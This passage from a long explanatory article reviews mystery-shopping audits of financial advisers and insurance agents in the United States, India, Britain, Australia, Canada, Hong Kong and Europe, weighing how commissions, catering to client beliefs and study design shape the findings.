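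Schoar cites a 2016 version of the study for these results, but the latest version on public record is from 2012. Mullainathan and colleagues released it through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates economists' work before peer review. NBER's entry lists no journal version, and the catalogue EconPapers also lists it as a working paper. The most widely cited audit of American financial advisers therefore seems never to have appeared in a journal. That doesn't make it wrong, but referees might have asked about the missing index visits and the shift from the simple gaps to the regression estimates.

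The slides also state that the effects were stronger for brokers than for advisers with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest. This difference would be very important if it held up. Schoar (2015) had earlier said in *Middle Class Economics Forum* that fiduciary advisers were less likely to move clients away from index funds or to reinforce mistaken beliefs. Neither document gives figures.

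The 2015 statement describes just over 250 visits in the Boston area, so the claim seems to be based on the original sample or something close to it. But that sample included too few advisers who didn't depend on commissions to compare them with those who did. Suppose, for example, that 20 of the 206 advisers in the table were fiduciaries. The estimated difference in how often fiduciaries and the other advisers argued against the client's portfolio would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The researchers would have about four visits from which to judge whether fiduciaries treated index clients better.

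Advisers also choose which kind of firm to join. Fiduciaries might give better advice because of their legal duty, their training, how they are paid or the sort of person who takes the job. Wealth Professional's *A “mystery shopper” study shows how a fiduciary standard makes FAs work* reports the comparison as if the standard made the difference. The Boston study randomly assigned clients to advisers but could not do the same with legal duties, so even a large gap between fiduciaries and other advisers would not prove that the standard caused it.

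### Objections to the study

Much of the case against the advisers assumes that an index fund is the right benchmark, so a believer in active management could object that the researchers marked advisers down just for disagreeing with them. This objection has some force for funds in bonds or small foreign companies, where active managers have done better, and the survey didn't record which category each recommended fund belonged to. It has less force for a client who already owned a cheap fund of large American companies. Most active funds in that market trail the index, and the researchers estimate that switching to one would cost the client about one percentage point a year. The client would bear that cost even if the adviser sincerely believed in active funds, though sincerity would change how we judge the adviser's motives.

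Others object that choosing funds is only a small part of an adviser's job. The clients with cash may be the best example. If shares earn 6 percentage points a year more than a riskless investment, moving two thirds of $80,000 into shares adds about $3,200 a year in expected return, while an active fund's extra fee would cost perhaps $500. These clients could be much better off with a conflicted adviser than with none, although they would take on more risk, which they had already said they were willing to do. This argument doesn't apply to the index clients, who already held shares. And an adviser could have given the cash clients the same mix of assets using index funds, saving them the $500.

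Advisers may also keep clients from selling in a panic, but auditors who visited for an hour in the summer of 2008 could not observe what advisers did for clients in the crash that followed. Mullainathan and colleagues doubt that this benefit matters much at the lower end of the market, since advisers can't justify spending much time on small accounts. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Auditors said in 70 percent of their reports that they would return to the adviser with their own money, so they evidently saw some value in the meetings.

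A related defence is that the higher fees pay for the advice. Someone who buys an index fund directly and hires an adviser by the hour also has to pay for advice, so it would be unfair to count the whole difference in fees between an active fund and an index fund as waste. But when advisers are paid through the products they sell, they earn nothing from a client who needs no new product, however useful their advice. The researchers' index clients were in that position. They could have benefited from an hour of reassurance, but an adviser paid by commission has no way to charge for it.

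The researchers set out to measure the advice available to someone with $50,000 or $100,000, and they studied the people such a client was likely to meet. Most of these people worked on commission at banks and retail investment firms, and the researchers didn't sort them by training or qualification. Some financial planners would therefore say that the study didn't test advisers at all, and we can conclude less from the results about independent planners who charge by the hour.

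The timing of the visits is a more awkward problem, because they began after the investment bank Bear Stearns had run into trouble and ended before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008. Falling share prices could have made advisers more wary of a bet on oil or mining companies, in which case the study understates how often they encourage returns chasing in a boom. Falling prices could also have made an S&P 500 index fund look like a poor choice to advisers who thought a good manager could avoid the worst losses. Mullainathan and colleagues acknowledge that changing conditions mattered especially for the recent winners. Comparing visits within the same month removes some of this effect, but it can't show what the gaps would have been in a calmer year.

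Finally, the results depend on what the auditors remembered and how they classified it, including whether they counted a lukewarm remark as discouragement. Mistakes unrelated to the portfolio would tend to make differences look smaller. For example, if auditors misjudged one answer in ten in each direction, a true gap of about 33 points would shrink to the observed 26. But mistakes that differ by portfolio could inflate the gap. If the auditors with the index funds were more likely to interpret a remark as criticism, some of the gap would come from the auditors rather than the advisers.

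## Do Indian life insurance agents go along with a client's mistaken belief?

In the Boston study, each client's belief came with a matching portfolio, so an adviser could have been reacting to either. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, varied clients' beliefs separately from their needs. Their auditors visited life insurance agents in India, and some said they had heard good things about a product that didn't suit them. The detailed results, in an earlier draft with the same title (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013), show that agents catered to these beliefs only a little, and usually in a way that cost them almost nothing.

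### Term insurance and whole life

Term insurance pays out if the client dies within a fixed period, such as 25 years, and pays nothing if they survive. Whole life insurance combines cover with savings, so it pays out either way, and its premiums are much higher. An endowment policy is similar but ends at a set age. Indian insurers use the names "whole life" and "endowment" loosely, and Anagol and colleagues treat both as whole life.

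They argue that whole life is a dominated product, meaning that an available alternative is better for every client of the relevant kind. The alternative is to buy term insurance and save the difference in premiums. Their main example is a 35-year-old man who wants Rs 500,000 of cover (about $10,000 in 2010) from the Life Insurance Corporation of India (LIC), the state-owned market leader:

- The endowment policy costs Rs 25,186 a year for 16 years and pays Rs 878,000 if he reaches 60.
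- The term policy costs Rs 2,767 a year for 25 years and pays nothing if he reaches 60.
- Choosing the term policy leaves him Rs 22,419 a year to save for the first 16 years.

Government savings certificates guaranteed 8 percent a year and had similar tax advantages. At that rate he would have about Rs 680,000 after 16 years. He would then stop saving and withdraw Rs 2,767 a year to pay the term policy's premiums. At 60 he would have Rs 1,321,686, 50 percent more than the endowment policy pays. If he died at 45, his family would receive Rs 824,774 instead of Rs 672,500. The savings part of the endowment policy earns only about 5.6 percent a year.

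One reason is that LIC's yearly bonuses don't compound. A 4 percent bonus on Rs 625,000 adds Rs 25,000 every year, or Rs 500,000 over 20 years, while compound growth at the same rate would add about Rs 744,000.

The 50 percent advantage is probably overstated, though. The payout of Rs 878,000 comes from LIC's sales documents, which assume lower bonuses than LIC had recently been paying. If bonuses stayed at their recent average of 4.4 percent of the original cover, the policy would pay about Rs 1,065,000, and term insurance plus savings would be worth 24 percent more. The comparison also assumes that new certificates continue to pay 8 percent.

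The private insurer ICICI Prudential offered a worse deal. A client who paid Rs 15,140 a year for ten years into its whole life policy, Rs 151,400 in all, got back Rs 137,782 if he survived. With the company's term policy and a savings account, he would have had Rs 169,942 and about ten times as much cover. Although this whole life policy returned less than the client had paid, agents often dismissed term insurance by saying that the premiums would be wasted if a client lived, whereas whole life would at least return his money.

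Whole life might still help people who struggle to save, because they lose a lot of money if they stop paying. Some policies return nothing if the client stops within three years. Other Indian products also encourage saving and pay more, such as the public provident fund, which locks money away for at least seven years. But Anagol and colleagues accept that an agent might reasonably recommend whole life to a client who lacks discipline.

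### What the agents earn

Commissions vary between insurers. Anagol and colleagues give the maximum rates that one Indian bank could earn by selling MetLife policies. The table applies those rates to the two LIC policies as an illustration, although LIC's own agents earned slightly less.

| | Endowment policy | Term policy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium | Rs 25,186 | Rs 2,767 |
| First-year commission | Rs 8,815 (35%) | Rs 692 (25%) |
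| Second-year commission | Rs 1,889 (7.5%) | Rs 138 (5%) |

The agent earns almost 13 times as much in the first year from the endowment policy as from term insurance, mostly because the premium is nine times as large. If the client spent the same amount on either product, selling term insurance would reduce the agent's first-year commission by less than a third. The agent therefore has a stronger incentive to keep the total premium high than to favor the endowment policy.

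### Eight versions of one client

In the first two dozen trial visits, every agent proposed whole life insurance. The researchers then had the auditors say they wanted insurance cover and preferred to save in a bank. Even so, only 9 percent of agents in the next 60 trial visits recommended term insurance alone.

The main experiment consisted of 557 visits to 304 agents. IFMR LEAD, an Indian research organisation, names the study's two cities as Chennai and Ahmedabad, and this experiment appears to have taken place in Chennai. The researchers randomly varied three parts of the script:

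- **Need:** the client wanted affordable cover in case he died early, or wanted to save but lacked the discipline.
- **Belief:** he had heard that term insurance was good, or that whole life was.
- **Source:** he had heard this from a friend, or from another agent he might buy from.

Unlike the Boston auditors, the Indian ones switched scripts from day to day, so the researchers could compare the same person's visits under different scripts. The auditors didn't know the hypotheses. To check that the auditors kept to the script, the researchers also sent them to an insurance agent who was in on the study, without telling them that he or she was.

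The table combines the two sources of the belief. The counts follow from the group sizes, rates and regression estimates in the 2013 draft.

| What the client needed | What he had heard was good | Visits | Agent's advice included term | Agent recommended only term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable cover | Term | 126 | 32 (25%) | 11 (9%) |
| Affordable cover | Whole life | 132 | 18 (14%) | 2 (2%) |
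| Help with saving | Term | 154 | 18 (12%) | 3 (2%) |
| Help with saving | Whole life | 145 | 3 (2%) | 0 |

Overall, 90 percent of recommendations included whole life insurance. When clients wanted affordable cover, 74 percent of agents recommended only whole life. Some agents tried hard to put clients off term insurance. One asked whether the client was planning to kill himself, another claimed that only government employees could have it, and a third described a whole life policy as term insurance.

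### How far a belief moved the agents

Across both needs, agents were about 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance when the client spoke well of it. They were about 13 points more likely to include it when the client needed affordable cover. Each estimate has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so Anagol and colleagues conclude that agents responded about equally to beliefs and needs.

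The best test of whether agents go along with a client's belief comes from visits where the client needed help with saving but said he had heard that term insurance was good. Term insurance paid the agent less and arguably suited this client less, so the main reason to suggest it was to agree with him. Agents included it in their recommendations in 12 percent of these visits, compared with 2 percent when a client with the same need said he had heard that whole life was good. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (the z-score is about 3.4). Some agents therefore did go along with the client, but in 88 percent of these visits the agent recommended no term insurance.

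When clients wanted affordable cover but had heard that whole life was good, agents included term insurance in only 14 percent of visits, compared with 25 percent when the client already favoured term. The higher commission on whole life may explain why both figures are low, but it can't explain the gap, because the commission was the same for both groups. Evidently, some agents who would have mentioned term insurance to a client who liked it didn't mention it to a mistaken client.

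Agents may have taken the client's remark as a clue about what he needed. A client who praises term insurance might not want to save through a policy, even if he says he does. Anagol and colleagues reply that agents would then have given the remark less weight when it contradicted the client's stated need, and the study found no such difference. But the estimate of that difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, as large as the effect of the belief, so it is weak evidence against the idea that agents used the remark as a clue.

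The clients also didn't insist on anything. In one version of the script, the client said he had heard the product might be good for him and suggested exploring it. An agent could mention term insurance in reply just to be polite. Clients with firmer beliefs might have influenced agents more.

### Did agreeing cost the agents money?

Agents recommended term insurance in 50 of the 280 visits in which the client spoke well of it, and in 36 of those 50 they recommended it alongside another policy. The total premium they suggested to clients who favoured term insurance was about 1 percent lower than for clients who favoured whole life, with a margin of error of about 10 percent. The recommended cover was about 13 percent higher, because term insurance provides much more cover for the same money.

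Most of these agents probably gave up very little commission. At the rates in the commission table, an agent who moved Rs 2,767 of the yearly premium from whole life to term insurance would lose about Rs 277 in the first year. The few who recommended only term insurance may have lost more, depending on the size of the policy.

Agents seem to have cared more about how much the client could pay than about how much cover he needed. The auditors reported that agents usually began by working out what the client could afford. When clients wanted affordable cover and favoured term insurance, agents who recommended term insurance suggested an average of Rs 2.3 million of cover for about Rs 31,000 a year, while those who recommended whole life suggested an average of Rs 522,000 for about Rs 28,000. The auditors' incomes and families were the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why one client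 should need more than four times as much cover as the other.

A later experiment suggests that agents follow a client's wishes much more readily when doing so doesn't reduce their commission. Auditors asked specifically about unit-linked insurance policies (ULIPs), which invest the savings part in shares and also paid high commissions. Before new disclosure rules took effect, agents recommended a ULIP in 83 percent of these visits. In another experiment in the same city, where clients asked for as much cover as possible, they did so in 18 percent. The comparison is rough because the clients stated different needs.

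### Rival agents and informed clients

A client who mentions another agent may find it easier to shop around, which should give the agent a reason to offer better advice. The 2013 draft reports such an effect only for clients who wanted affordable cover and had heard that whole life was good. Agents' advice included term insurance in 11 of 57 visits (19 percent) when the client had heard this from a rival agent, and in 7 of 75 (9 percent) when he had heard it from a friend. In the other three groups, the source made almost no difference to how often agents included term insurance.

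This isn't strong evidence that competition improves advice. The simple gap has a z-score of only about 1.6, although Anagol and colleagues report a statistically significant result from their regression. They also find that competition made agents more likely to recommend term insurance alone, but in a different group, clients who wanted affordable cover and already favoured term. Both results have plausible explanations, but with several groups and two measures, a few large gaps can appear by chance. Competition was a main finding in the draft's abstract but does not appear in the published article's abstract.

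Even if the effect is real, it may have more to do with manners than with competition. An agent could offend a client by contradicting the client's friend, but looks more competent when correcting a rival agent.

Anagol and colleagues also present a model in which competition between insurers makes whole life more expensive. Informed clients buy the cheapest term insurance. Uninformed clients buy whole life from the agent who makes the most effort, so insurers compete for them by paying agents more. Let α be the price at which nobody would buy cover, k the cost of providing it, and b how strongly one insurer's commission draws customers away from the other. With two insurers, the commission and price of whole life are:

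- commission = (α − k) ÷ (3 − 2b)
- price = (α + k + commission) ÷ 2

Suppose α is 100 and k is 10. A monopolist charges 55 for term insurance and 70 for whole life, including a commission of 30. With two insurers and b equal to 0.5, term insurance falls to 10, but whole life rises to 77.5, including a commission of 45. In the model, competition therefore helps informed clients and hurts uninformed ones. The audits didn't test the model's assumption that uninformed clients don't compare insurers' prices.

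The researchers tested whether agents treated informed clients better, in 217 visits in the second city. All the clients wanted as much cover as possible and didn't want to use insurance as an investment. Some said they found life insurance hard to understand, while others said they had shopped around and knew the main types of policy. Agents included term insurance in their recommendations in 18 percent of visits by clients who said they found it hard to understand and 27 percent of visits by informed clients, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They were only about 2 percentage points more likely to recommend term insurance alone to informed clients, well within the margin of error. As in the main experiment, agents who adjusted their advice tended to add a term policy without dropping whole life.

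### When agents had to disclose one commission

From 1 July 2010, India's insurance regulator required agents to tell clients how much commission they would earn on a ULIP, but not on other whole life policies. Agents already had to disclose a ULIP's total charges, so the new rule only added information about how much of those charges went to the agent.

Anagol and colleagues compared 149 visits shortly before the rule with 108 afterwards. The auditors asked about ULIPs in both periods.

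| The agent's advice included | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| ULIP | 83% | 56% |
| Other whole life policy | 15% | 43% |
| Term insurance | 1% | 1% |

When agents had to disclose their commission on ULIPs, they shifted towards recommending whole life insurance, whose commission they didn't have to disclose. The researchers say whole life paid agents even more than ULIPs. Agents were no more likely to mention term insurance, and the cover and premium they recommended didn't clearly change.

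The researchers couldn't randomly assign the rule, and the earlier and later visits differed in other ways. LIC agents made up 44 percent of the earlier visits and 58 percent of the later ones, and agents for state-owned insurers were about 42 points less likely to recommend ULIPs anyway. This shift could explain about 6 points of the fall. After adjusting for the type of insurer, the auditor and the place of the meeting, the researchers estimate a fall of 19 points. The weekly figures also dropped as soon as the rule took effect, so the rule probably caused much of the change. But the fall was clear only among agents for state-owned insurers, at 30 points. Among private insurers' agents, it was 7 points and could be due to chance.

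The auditors also asked about commissions in a randomly chosen set of visits. Asking made no detectable difference to which product agents recommended, before or after the rule. The results don't suggest that clients can get better advice just by asking what the agent earns. They also can't show what would happen if agents had to disclose their commission on every policy, since agents would then have no similar product exempt from disclosure to recommend instead.

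### How far the results apply

Bad advice was unusually easy to identify in life insurance because the researchers could calculate the cost of choosing the wrong policy. Recommending a fund that charges one percentage point too much is a less obvious mistake, and the adviser may have a better excuse for it. At the time, the agents could sell for only one insurer, so they had less freedom than an independent adviser to suggest alternatives.

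As in Boston, the auditors saw only first meetings. Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues (2020) acknowledge the same limit in *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, their audit of advisers in Hong Kong, but find it hard to imagine why advice would be systematically worse at the first meeting than later. Later meetings may matter less in India, because agents tried to close the sale on the first visit and a client who bought the wrong policy would lose money by cancelling it early.

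In 2012, after the visits, the regulator capped commissions on policies with limited terms. That doesn't seem to have ended the problem. FinDev Gateway (2024) reports that the regulator received about 124,000 complaints against life insurers in 2022–23, a fifth of them about unfair business practices, although the number of complaints doesn't measure how often agents give bad advice.

The study also had no comparison group of salaried agents, so it can't show how much of the bad advice was due to commissions. In the main experiment, agents for state-owned insurers were 12 percentage points less likely than others to include term insurance, but this could reflect their training, their pay or the kind of clients they were used to. Some agents may not have known that whole life was a poor deal, since the official study guide for new agents said that no combination of other products could replace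 it. In a follow-up survey, Anagol and colleagues found signs that both commissions and agents' limited knowledge contributed to the poor advice.

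## What have mystery shoppers found in other countries?

In most other countries, mystery shoppers have presented advisers with a need, such as saving for retirement, rather than a mistaken belief, so their visits can show whether the advice suited the client but not whether advisers reinforce mistakes. Regulators in Britain, Australia and Canada found most of the advice acceptable, although the share of poor advice ranged from about one in seven to two in five. The results of an academic audit in Hong Kong were worse, partly because it used a different standard.

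### Hong Kong: single shares and local shares

Bhattacharya and colleagues sent auditors to local advisory firms in 2018 and 2019 and obtained 463 usable visits to 65 firms. All the auditors wanted to invest the same amount for retirement. The researchers varied the client's sex and three other traits:

- **Risk tolerance:** the client could afford to lose some money, or wanted something safe.
- **Confidence:** the client usually made financial decisions alone and came only because a friend insisted, or had never made an important one.
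- **Outlook:** the client planned to retire in Hong Kong, or was thinking of moving to Canada.

None of these is a mistaken belief about investing. A client who says "I was born here and intend to retire here" hasn't claimed that Hong Kong shares are a better investment than foreign ones.

The researchers counted advice as undiversified if the adviser recommended only individual risky securities, such as shares in two or three companies, and as home-biased if the adviser recommended only Hong Kong investments. Following either kind of advice, like holding too much employer stock, adds risk without adding expected return, so even a client who enjoys risk could do better. The test is lenient in that a single mention of a broad fund made the advice "diversified". It also ignores fees. The researchers couldn't use the cheapest index fund as a benchmark, as one could in Boston, because only three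 funds in Hong Kong tracked the broad market.

The firms were of two types. Securities firms trade on the stock exchange and keep the whole commission on each trade. Financial planners pass orders to a broker and share the commission, but they also sell funds and insurance and charge higher fees based on the client's assets.

| | Securities firms | Financial planners |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 388 | 75 |
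| Undiversified advice, all clients | 41% | 25% |
| Undiversified advice, men | 39% | 14% |
| Undiversified advice, women | 43% | 37% |
| Home-biased advice, all clients | 40% | 35% |
| Home-biased advice, men | 36% | 24% |
| Home-biased advice, women | 43% | 45% |

Across both types, 38 percent of visits ended in undiversified advice and 39 percent in home-biased advice. These percentages include 139 visits in which the adviser recommended no product, which count as acceptable. Of the 324 visits with a recommendation, 55 percent ended in undiversified advice.

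Securities firms gave undiversified advice more often, as one would expect from their commissions. But the two types of firm may differ in ways other than how they are paid, as may the brokers and fiduciaries in the Boston study.

The result in the paper's title, that women get worse advice, comes from a small number of visits to planners, who gave undiversified advice to 5 of 37 men and 14 of 38 women. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance (the z-score is about 2.3). It is less certain that planners and securities firms differ in how they treat women. The gap was 23 percentage points at planners and 3 points at securities firms, but the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points.

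### Did the Hong Kong advisers cater?

Bhattacharya and colleagues explain their results with a model in which catering and commissions work together. An adviser's expected gain is

(fee + commission) × probability that the client stays − cost of giving bad advice

Worse advice earns a higher commission, because a client who buys several individual shares trades more than one who buys a broad fund. But the adviser may also face a legal penalty or a bad conscience for giving it. Clients are more likely to stay if the advice matches their tastes, and less likely if they know enough to see that it is bad. The adviser therefore lets the advice get worse until the extra commission, multiplied by the chance that the client stays, no longer outweighs the extra penalty or guilt.

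As an invented example, suppose a slightly worse recommendation adds $100 in commission if the client stays. A client who likes the recommendation stays with a probability of 0.8, and an indifferent client stays with a probability of 0.5, so the added commission is worth an average of $80 or $50 to the adviser. Catering to the client is therefore worth $30. If the adviser must give half the commission to a broker, the two values fall to $40 and $25, and catering is worth $15. In this model, the temptation to cater grows with the commission.

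The model predicts that risk-tolerant and confident clients will hear more recommendations for single shares, and that clients who plan to stay in Hong Kong will hear more for local investments. The results from all 463 visits supported only the prediction about confidence. Confident clients received undiversified advice about 11 percentage points more often, with a margin of error of 9 points. Risk tolerance had no detectable effect on undiversified advice, and planning to stay in Hong Kong had none on home-biased advice. Risk-tolerant clients received home-biased advice about 20 points less often, perhaps because advisers saw foreign shares as riskier.

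Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that the planners catered mainly to women, whom they expected to know less about finance. Among confident clients of planners, women received undiversified advice 35 points more often than men. But that gap could come from sex alone. Testing whether planners catered to confidence requires comparing confident women with unconfident women, and that gap was 28 points and only borderline significant. The corresponding gaps for risk tolerance and outlook were 23 and 13 points, each with a margin of error of 30 points or more. The study also did not measure what the planners believed about women's knowledge, although the explanation depends on it.

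As in Boston, each auditor played only one character, so a character's apparent effect could partly come from the four people who played it. The sample also left out multinational firms, as well as banks, whose advisers would see only existing customers.

### British banks: mostly good advice, with one exception

The FCA's *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013) reviewed 231 mystery-shopping visits to six large banks and building societies in Britain between March and September 2012. The Financial Services Authority, the regulator that the FCA replaced in 2013, commissioned the visits. Each shopper asked how to invest £30,000 to £40,000 for growth and otherwise answered from his or her own life, without a script. Shoppers recorded the meetings, so the assessors didn't have to rely on anyone's memory.

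About three quarters of the shoppers received good advice. The advice was unsuitable in 11 percent of visits, and in another 15 percent the adviser gathered too little information for the regulator to judge the advice. The most common fault was a recommendation that didn't match the risk the client was willing and able to take. One adviser learned that a client had about £9,000 of credit card debt and was making only the minimum payments, then recommended an investment fund rather than paying off the card.

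The unsuitable advice was heavily concentrated in visits where the shopper wanted the money back after three or four years. That is too short for most investments, and good advice would probably have been to use a savings account. These visits made up about 10 percent of the 231, or about 23, and a majority ended in unsuitable advice. They therefore accounted for at least 12 of the roughly 25 unsuitable cases in the whole exercise. Among the other 208 or so shoppers, who could leave their money for five years or more, the unsuitable share was at most about 6 percent.

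These short-term clients resemble the Boston clients with index funds, because in both cases the best advice would have left the adviser with no investment to sell. One client wanted to invest for three years to help her son buy a house. The adviser tried to persuade her to invest for longer and, when she refused, recommended a medium- to long-term product anyway, redefining "medium term" as three to five years. This looks like steering, because an adviser who was catering to her would have accepted the three years.

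The FCA found other cases in which advisers had all the facts they needed and still recommended an unsuitable product. It suspected that bonuses and sales targets played a part, but couldn't test this because it didn't compare advisers under different pay schemes. At the time, customers commonly paid for the banks' advice through commission built into product charges. Britain banned such commissions on investment advice at the end of 2012, as WealthBriefing notes, so the findings come from the old system.

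The headline figure may also make advisers look somewhat better than they were. The research firm screened out people with more than £15,000 of unsecured debt and limited the number who refused all investment risk, because advisers might have sent these people away without recommending an investment. That made sense for a study of investment recommendations, but it removed many of the clients who should have been told to buy nothing, and advisers did worst with those clients.

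"Good advice" also doesn't mean that the adviser explained it properly. Disclosure was unacceptable in 42 percent of visits. One adviser told a client "you don't pay me a penny", although the client would have paid through product charges. In 17 percent of visits, the written report was misleading or left out the drawbacks. A client who wanted her money in three years for a holiday received a report saying that she wanted to invest for at least five. Another adviser entered a 20-year term into the bank's software because a shorter one would have produced a more cautious recommendation.

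In 2016 the FCA began its *Assessing Suitability Review*, which examined a sample of advice files. A file review can cover many more advisers than mystery shopping, but if an adviser has written down the wrong term, the recommendation will look suitable on paper.

### Australian retirees who liked poor advice

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's markets regulator, also used real clients. For its *Shadow shopping study of retirement advice* (2012), ASIC collected 64 cases of advice that clients aged 50 to 68 received in 2011, and its own analysts graded them. They rated 25 cases poor (39 percent), 37 adequate (58 percent) and 2 good (3 percent). Because the sample was small, the share of poor advice has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

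The Australian Government's *Best interests duty* (2012), a paper on reforming advisers' duties, explains that the "poor" cases failed the existing legal requirement for appropriate advice. It also points to evidence of conflicts of interest, such as advisers' links to the companies that issued the products. Money Management, a trade publication, quotes ASIC's finding that some advisers moved clients into their own firm's products even though these were more expensive or the switch was otherwise hard to justify.

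The clients thought much better of the advice than the analysts did. According to InvestSMART's *Financial advisers don't make the grade*, 86 percent believed they had received good advice. If that figure covers all 64 clients, about 55 believed this. ASIC rated the advice adequate or good for only 39, so at least 16 of the 25 clients who received poor advice must have believed it was good. InvestSMART also reports that 81 percent trusted the advice "a lot", which by the same reasoning includes at least 13 of those 25.

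In a speech later that year, ASIC (2012) added that some clients who received better advice rated it lower than others rated poor advice, and that good advice isn't always what a client hopes to hear. If clients judge advisers this way, an adviser who wants to be hired again has a reason to tell them what they hope to hear. But "some" could mean very few clients, and this doesn't show that worse advice generally earned higher ratings.

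*Mystery shopping at domestic retail banks*, a later report by the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC), found a similar disconnect. Shoppers who met with pressure, misleading information or an inappropriate recommendation tended to rate the visit lower, but a notable share of them still rated it positively. Client satisfaction is therefore some evidence of the quality of advice, but not enough to replace an expert's assessment. The same caution applies to the Boston auditors, who said in most of their reports that they would go back to the adviser.

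In 78 percent of the Australian cases, the adviser earned product commissions or a percentage of the client's assets. Without random assignment, the study can't separate the effect of either kind of pay from other differences between the cases. The advantage of using real clients is that the analysts could judge the advice given to people whose own retirements were at stake.

### Ontario: one set of results, two readings

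The Ontario Securities Commission's *Mystery Shopping for Investment Advice* (2015) describes a joint exercise by three Canadian regulators. Shoppers visited investment dealers, mutual fund dealers, portfolio managers and dealers in unlisted securities. MoneySense's *Shopping for investment advice difficult* reports 105 visits between July and November 2014, and Advisor.ca reports that 88 of them produced enough information to assess.

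The regulators judged 86 percent of the product recommendations suitable and the other 14 percent too concentrated, according to Rickard (2015), in *Mystery Shoppers Report on Financial Advisors*. These percentages exclude the many visits that ended without a recommendation. The MFDA, which oversaw mutual fund dealers, reports in its *Mystery Shop Report* (2015) that only 11 of 34 visits to such dealers led to a recommendation. Investment Executive adds that two of those 11 recommendations broke the rules even though both were suitable, so a client can receive a suitable product from an adviser who didn't follow the proper process. Some of the other groups were even smaller, and Rickard notes that one result came from a sample of six.

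An industry lawyer told Advisor.ca that advisers had done "even better than anticipated". The Investor Advisory Panel's *Response to the OSC's Report, "Mystery Shopping for Investment Advice"* (2015), written for the same regulator on behalf of investors, concluded that the current rules were not working. The results give some support to both views. Most of the recommended products were suitable, but advisers discussed fees in only 56 percent of visits. Even so, 88 percent of the shoppers who received a recommendation felt well informed. Shoppers brought investing scenarios rather than mistaken beliefs, so the results don't show whether advisers correct their clients.

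### The rest of Europe

The European exercises are harder to use because many of them didn't measure the quality of recommendations. Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, carried out 11 exercises and described them in *Mystery Shopping Exercise into Client Onboarding Practices and Corresponding Investor Experience* (2023). Each consisted of one introductory meeting, and none produced a specific recommendation. A regulator can learn from such a meeting whether the adviser asks the right questions, but not whether the adviser would later sell the client something unsuitable.

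The 2 Degrees Investing Initiative's *Please Don't Let Them Be Misunderstood!* (2022) reports on 210 visits in Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland and Romania in late 2021. The clients wanted their savings to serve environmental or social aims, and advisers differed widely in how they dealt with this. These aims were preferences rather than mistakes, so an adviser who took them into account wasn't harmfully catering to the client, and one who ignored them failed the client.

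France's markets regulator, the AMF, uses a design closer to the academic audits. Its *Results of the two 'risk averse' and 'risk loving' mystery shopping campaigns* covers visits to 11 banks in the winter of 2018–19. Shoppers posed as a cautious client in 110 visits and as a client who welcomed risk in another 110. The regulator has repeated such campaigns since 2011. The comparison shows whether banks adapt their advice to the client, but again it doesn't test whether they correct mistakes, because an appetite for risk isn't an error.

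The European Commission has used mystery shopping to study what products cost and how easily customers can find them. *Commission Publishes Study of EU Market in Retail Investment Products* (2018), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes one such study in 15 member states. In another study, the Commission examined 176 products and found that those paying commissions to sellers cost 24 to 26 percent more than those that didn't. An earlier version gave the figure as 35 percent. The price gap is relevant to steering, but the study compared products rather than advisers' behaviour, and part of the higher price may pay for advice.

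The European consumer organisation BEUC goes further in *The case for banning commissions* (2019), which argues that recommendations were "often" out of line with the client's profile in mystery shopping by supervisors and BEUC's own members. BEUC was campaigning against commissions, and "often" could mean the 11 percent found in British banks or a much higher share.

### Why the percentages don't add up to one number

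The table sets these audits beside those from Boston and India.

| Country and time of visits | Visits or cases | Did the client present a mistaken belief? | Poor or dominated advice | How advisers or their firms earned money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Boston), 2008 | 284 | Yes, with two of four portfolios | 85% argued against the index funds | Mostly commission |
| India (life insurance), around 2010 | 557 | Yes, in some versions of the script | 90% of recommendations included whole life | Commission |
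| Australia, 2011 | 64 | No | 39% poor | Commission or a percentage of assets in 78% of cases |
| United Kingdom, 2012 | 231 | No | 11% unsuitable, 15% too little information | Commission through product charges |
| Canada (Ontario), 2014 | 105, of which 88 usable | No | 14% of recommendations too concentrated | Results not split by type of pay |
| Hong Kong, 2018–19 | 463 | No | 38% undiversified, 39% home-biased | Commission, plus percentage fees mainly at planners |

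An average of the percentages would be meaningless, because the researchers counted different things. In a hypothetical set of 100 visits, advisers recommend nothing in 40, an expensive fund that is too risky for the client in 10, an expensive fund with the right level of risk in 30, and a cheap index fund in 20. A regulator who checks only the level of risk would report poor advice in 10 percent of all visits, or in 17 percent of visits that ended with a recommendation. A researcher who counts every expensive fund as a mistake would report 40 percent of all visits, or 67 percent of those with a recommendation.

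The choice of clients matters just as much, as the British short-term investors show. If the regulator had given half the shoppers, rather than a tenth, a three-year horizon, the share of unsuitable advice would probably have been around 30 percent, with no change in how any adviser behaved. The Boston researchers chose a client who needed almost nothing, which is a severe test for an adviser who earns a living from sales.

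For the same reason, the table can't show which form of pay leads to the best advice. The countries differ in their laws, products and clients, and commissions were part of advisers' pay almost everywhere. The visits are also several years old.

The favourable results still deserve considerable weight. The British study has the best evidence of what advisers said because it used recordings, and its assessors had no obvious reason to favour the banks. The study suggests that a client with an ordinary need and at least five years to invest usually left with something suitable. Anyone who knew only the Boston and Indian results might have expected much worse.

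But suitability is a lower standard than correcting a mistake. The British assessors marked advice down mainly over the client's risk, circumstances and time horizon, not over whether a cheaper fund would have done the same job. A Boston adviser who moved a client from a cheap index fund into an expensive active fund with similar risk might well have passed.

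## Do advisers give bad advice for money, to please, or because they believe it?

The audits recorded what advisers recommended but not why. Those who gave bad advice may have wanted the commission, feared losing the client, or believed what they said. Economists have a theory for each motive. A study of Canadian advisers' own savings gives unusually direct evidence of what advisers believe.

### Money: a commission weighed against a penalty

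Inderst and Ottaviani (2009), in *Misselling through Agents*, model a firm whose salespeople must both find customers and advise them on whether the product suits them. A commission gives salespeople a reason to look for customers, but also to sell to people who would be better off without the product. Unsuitable sales later cost the firm money, for example in fines or compensation, so when it sets commissions it weighs those losses against the cost of getting salespeople to work.

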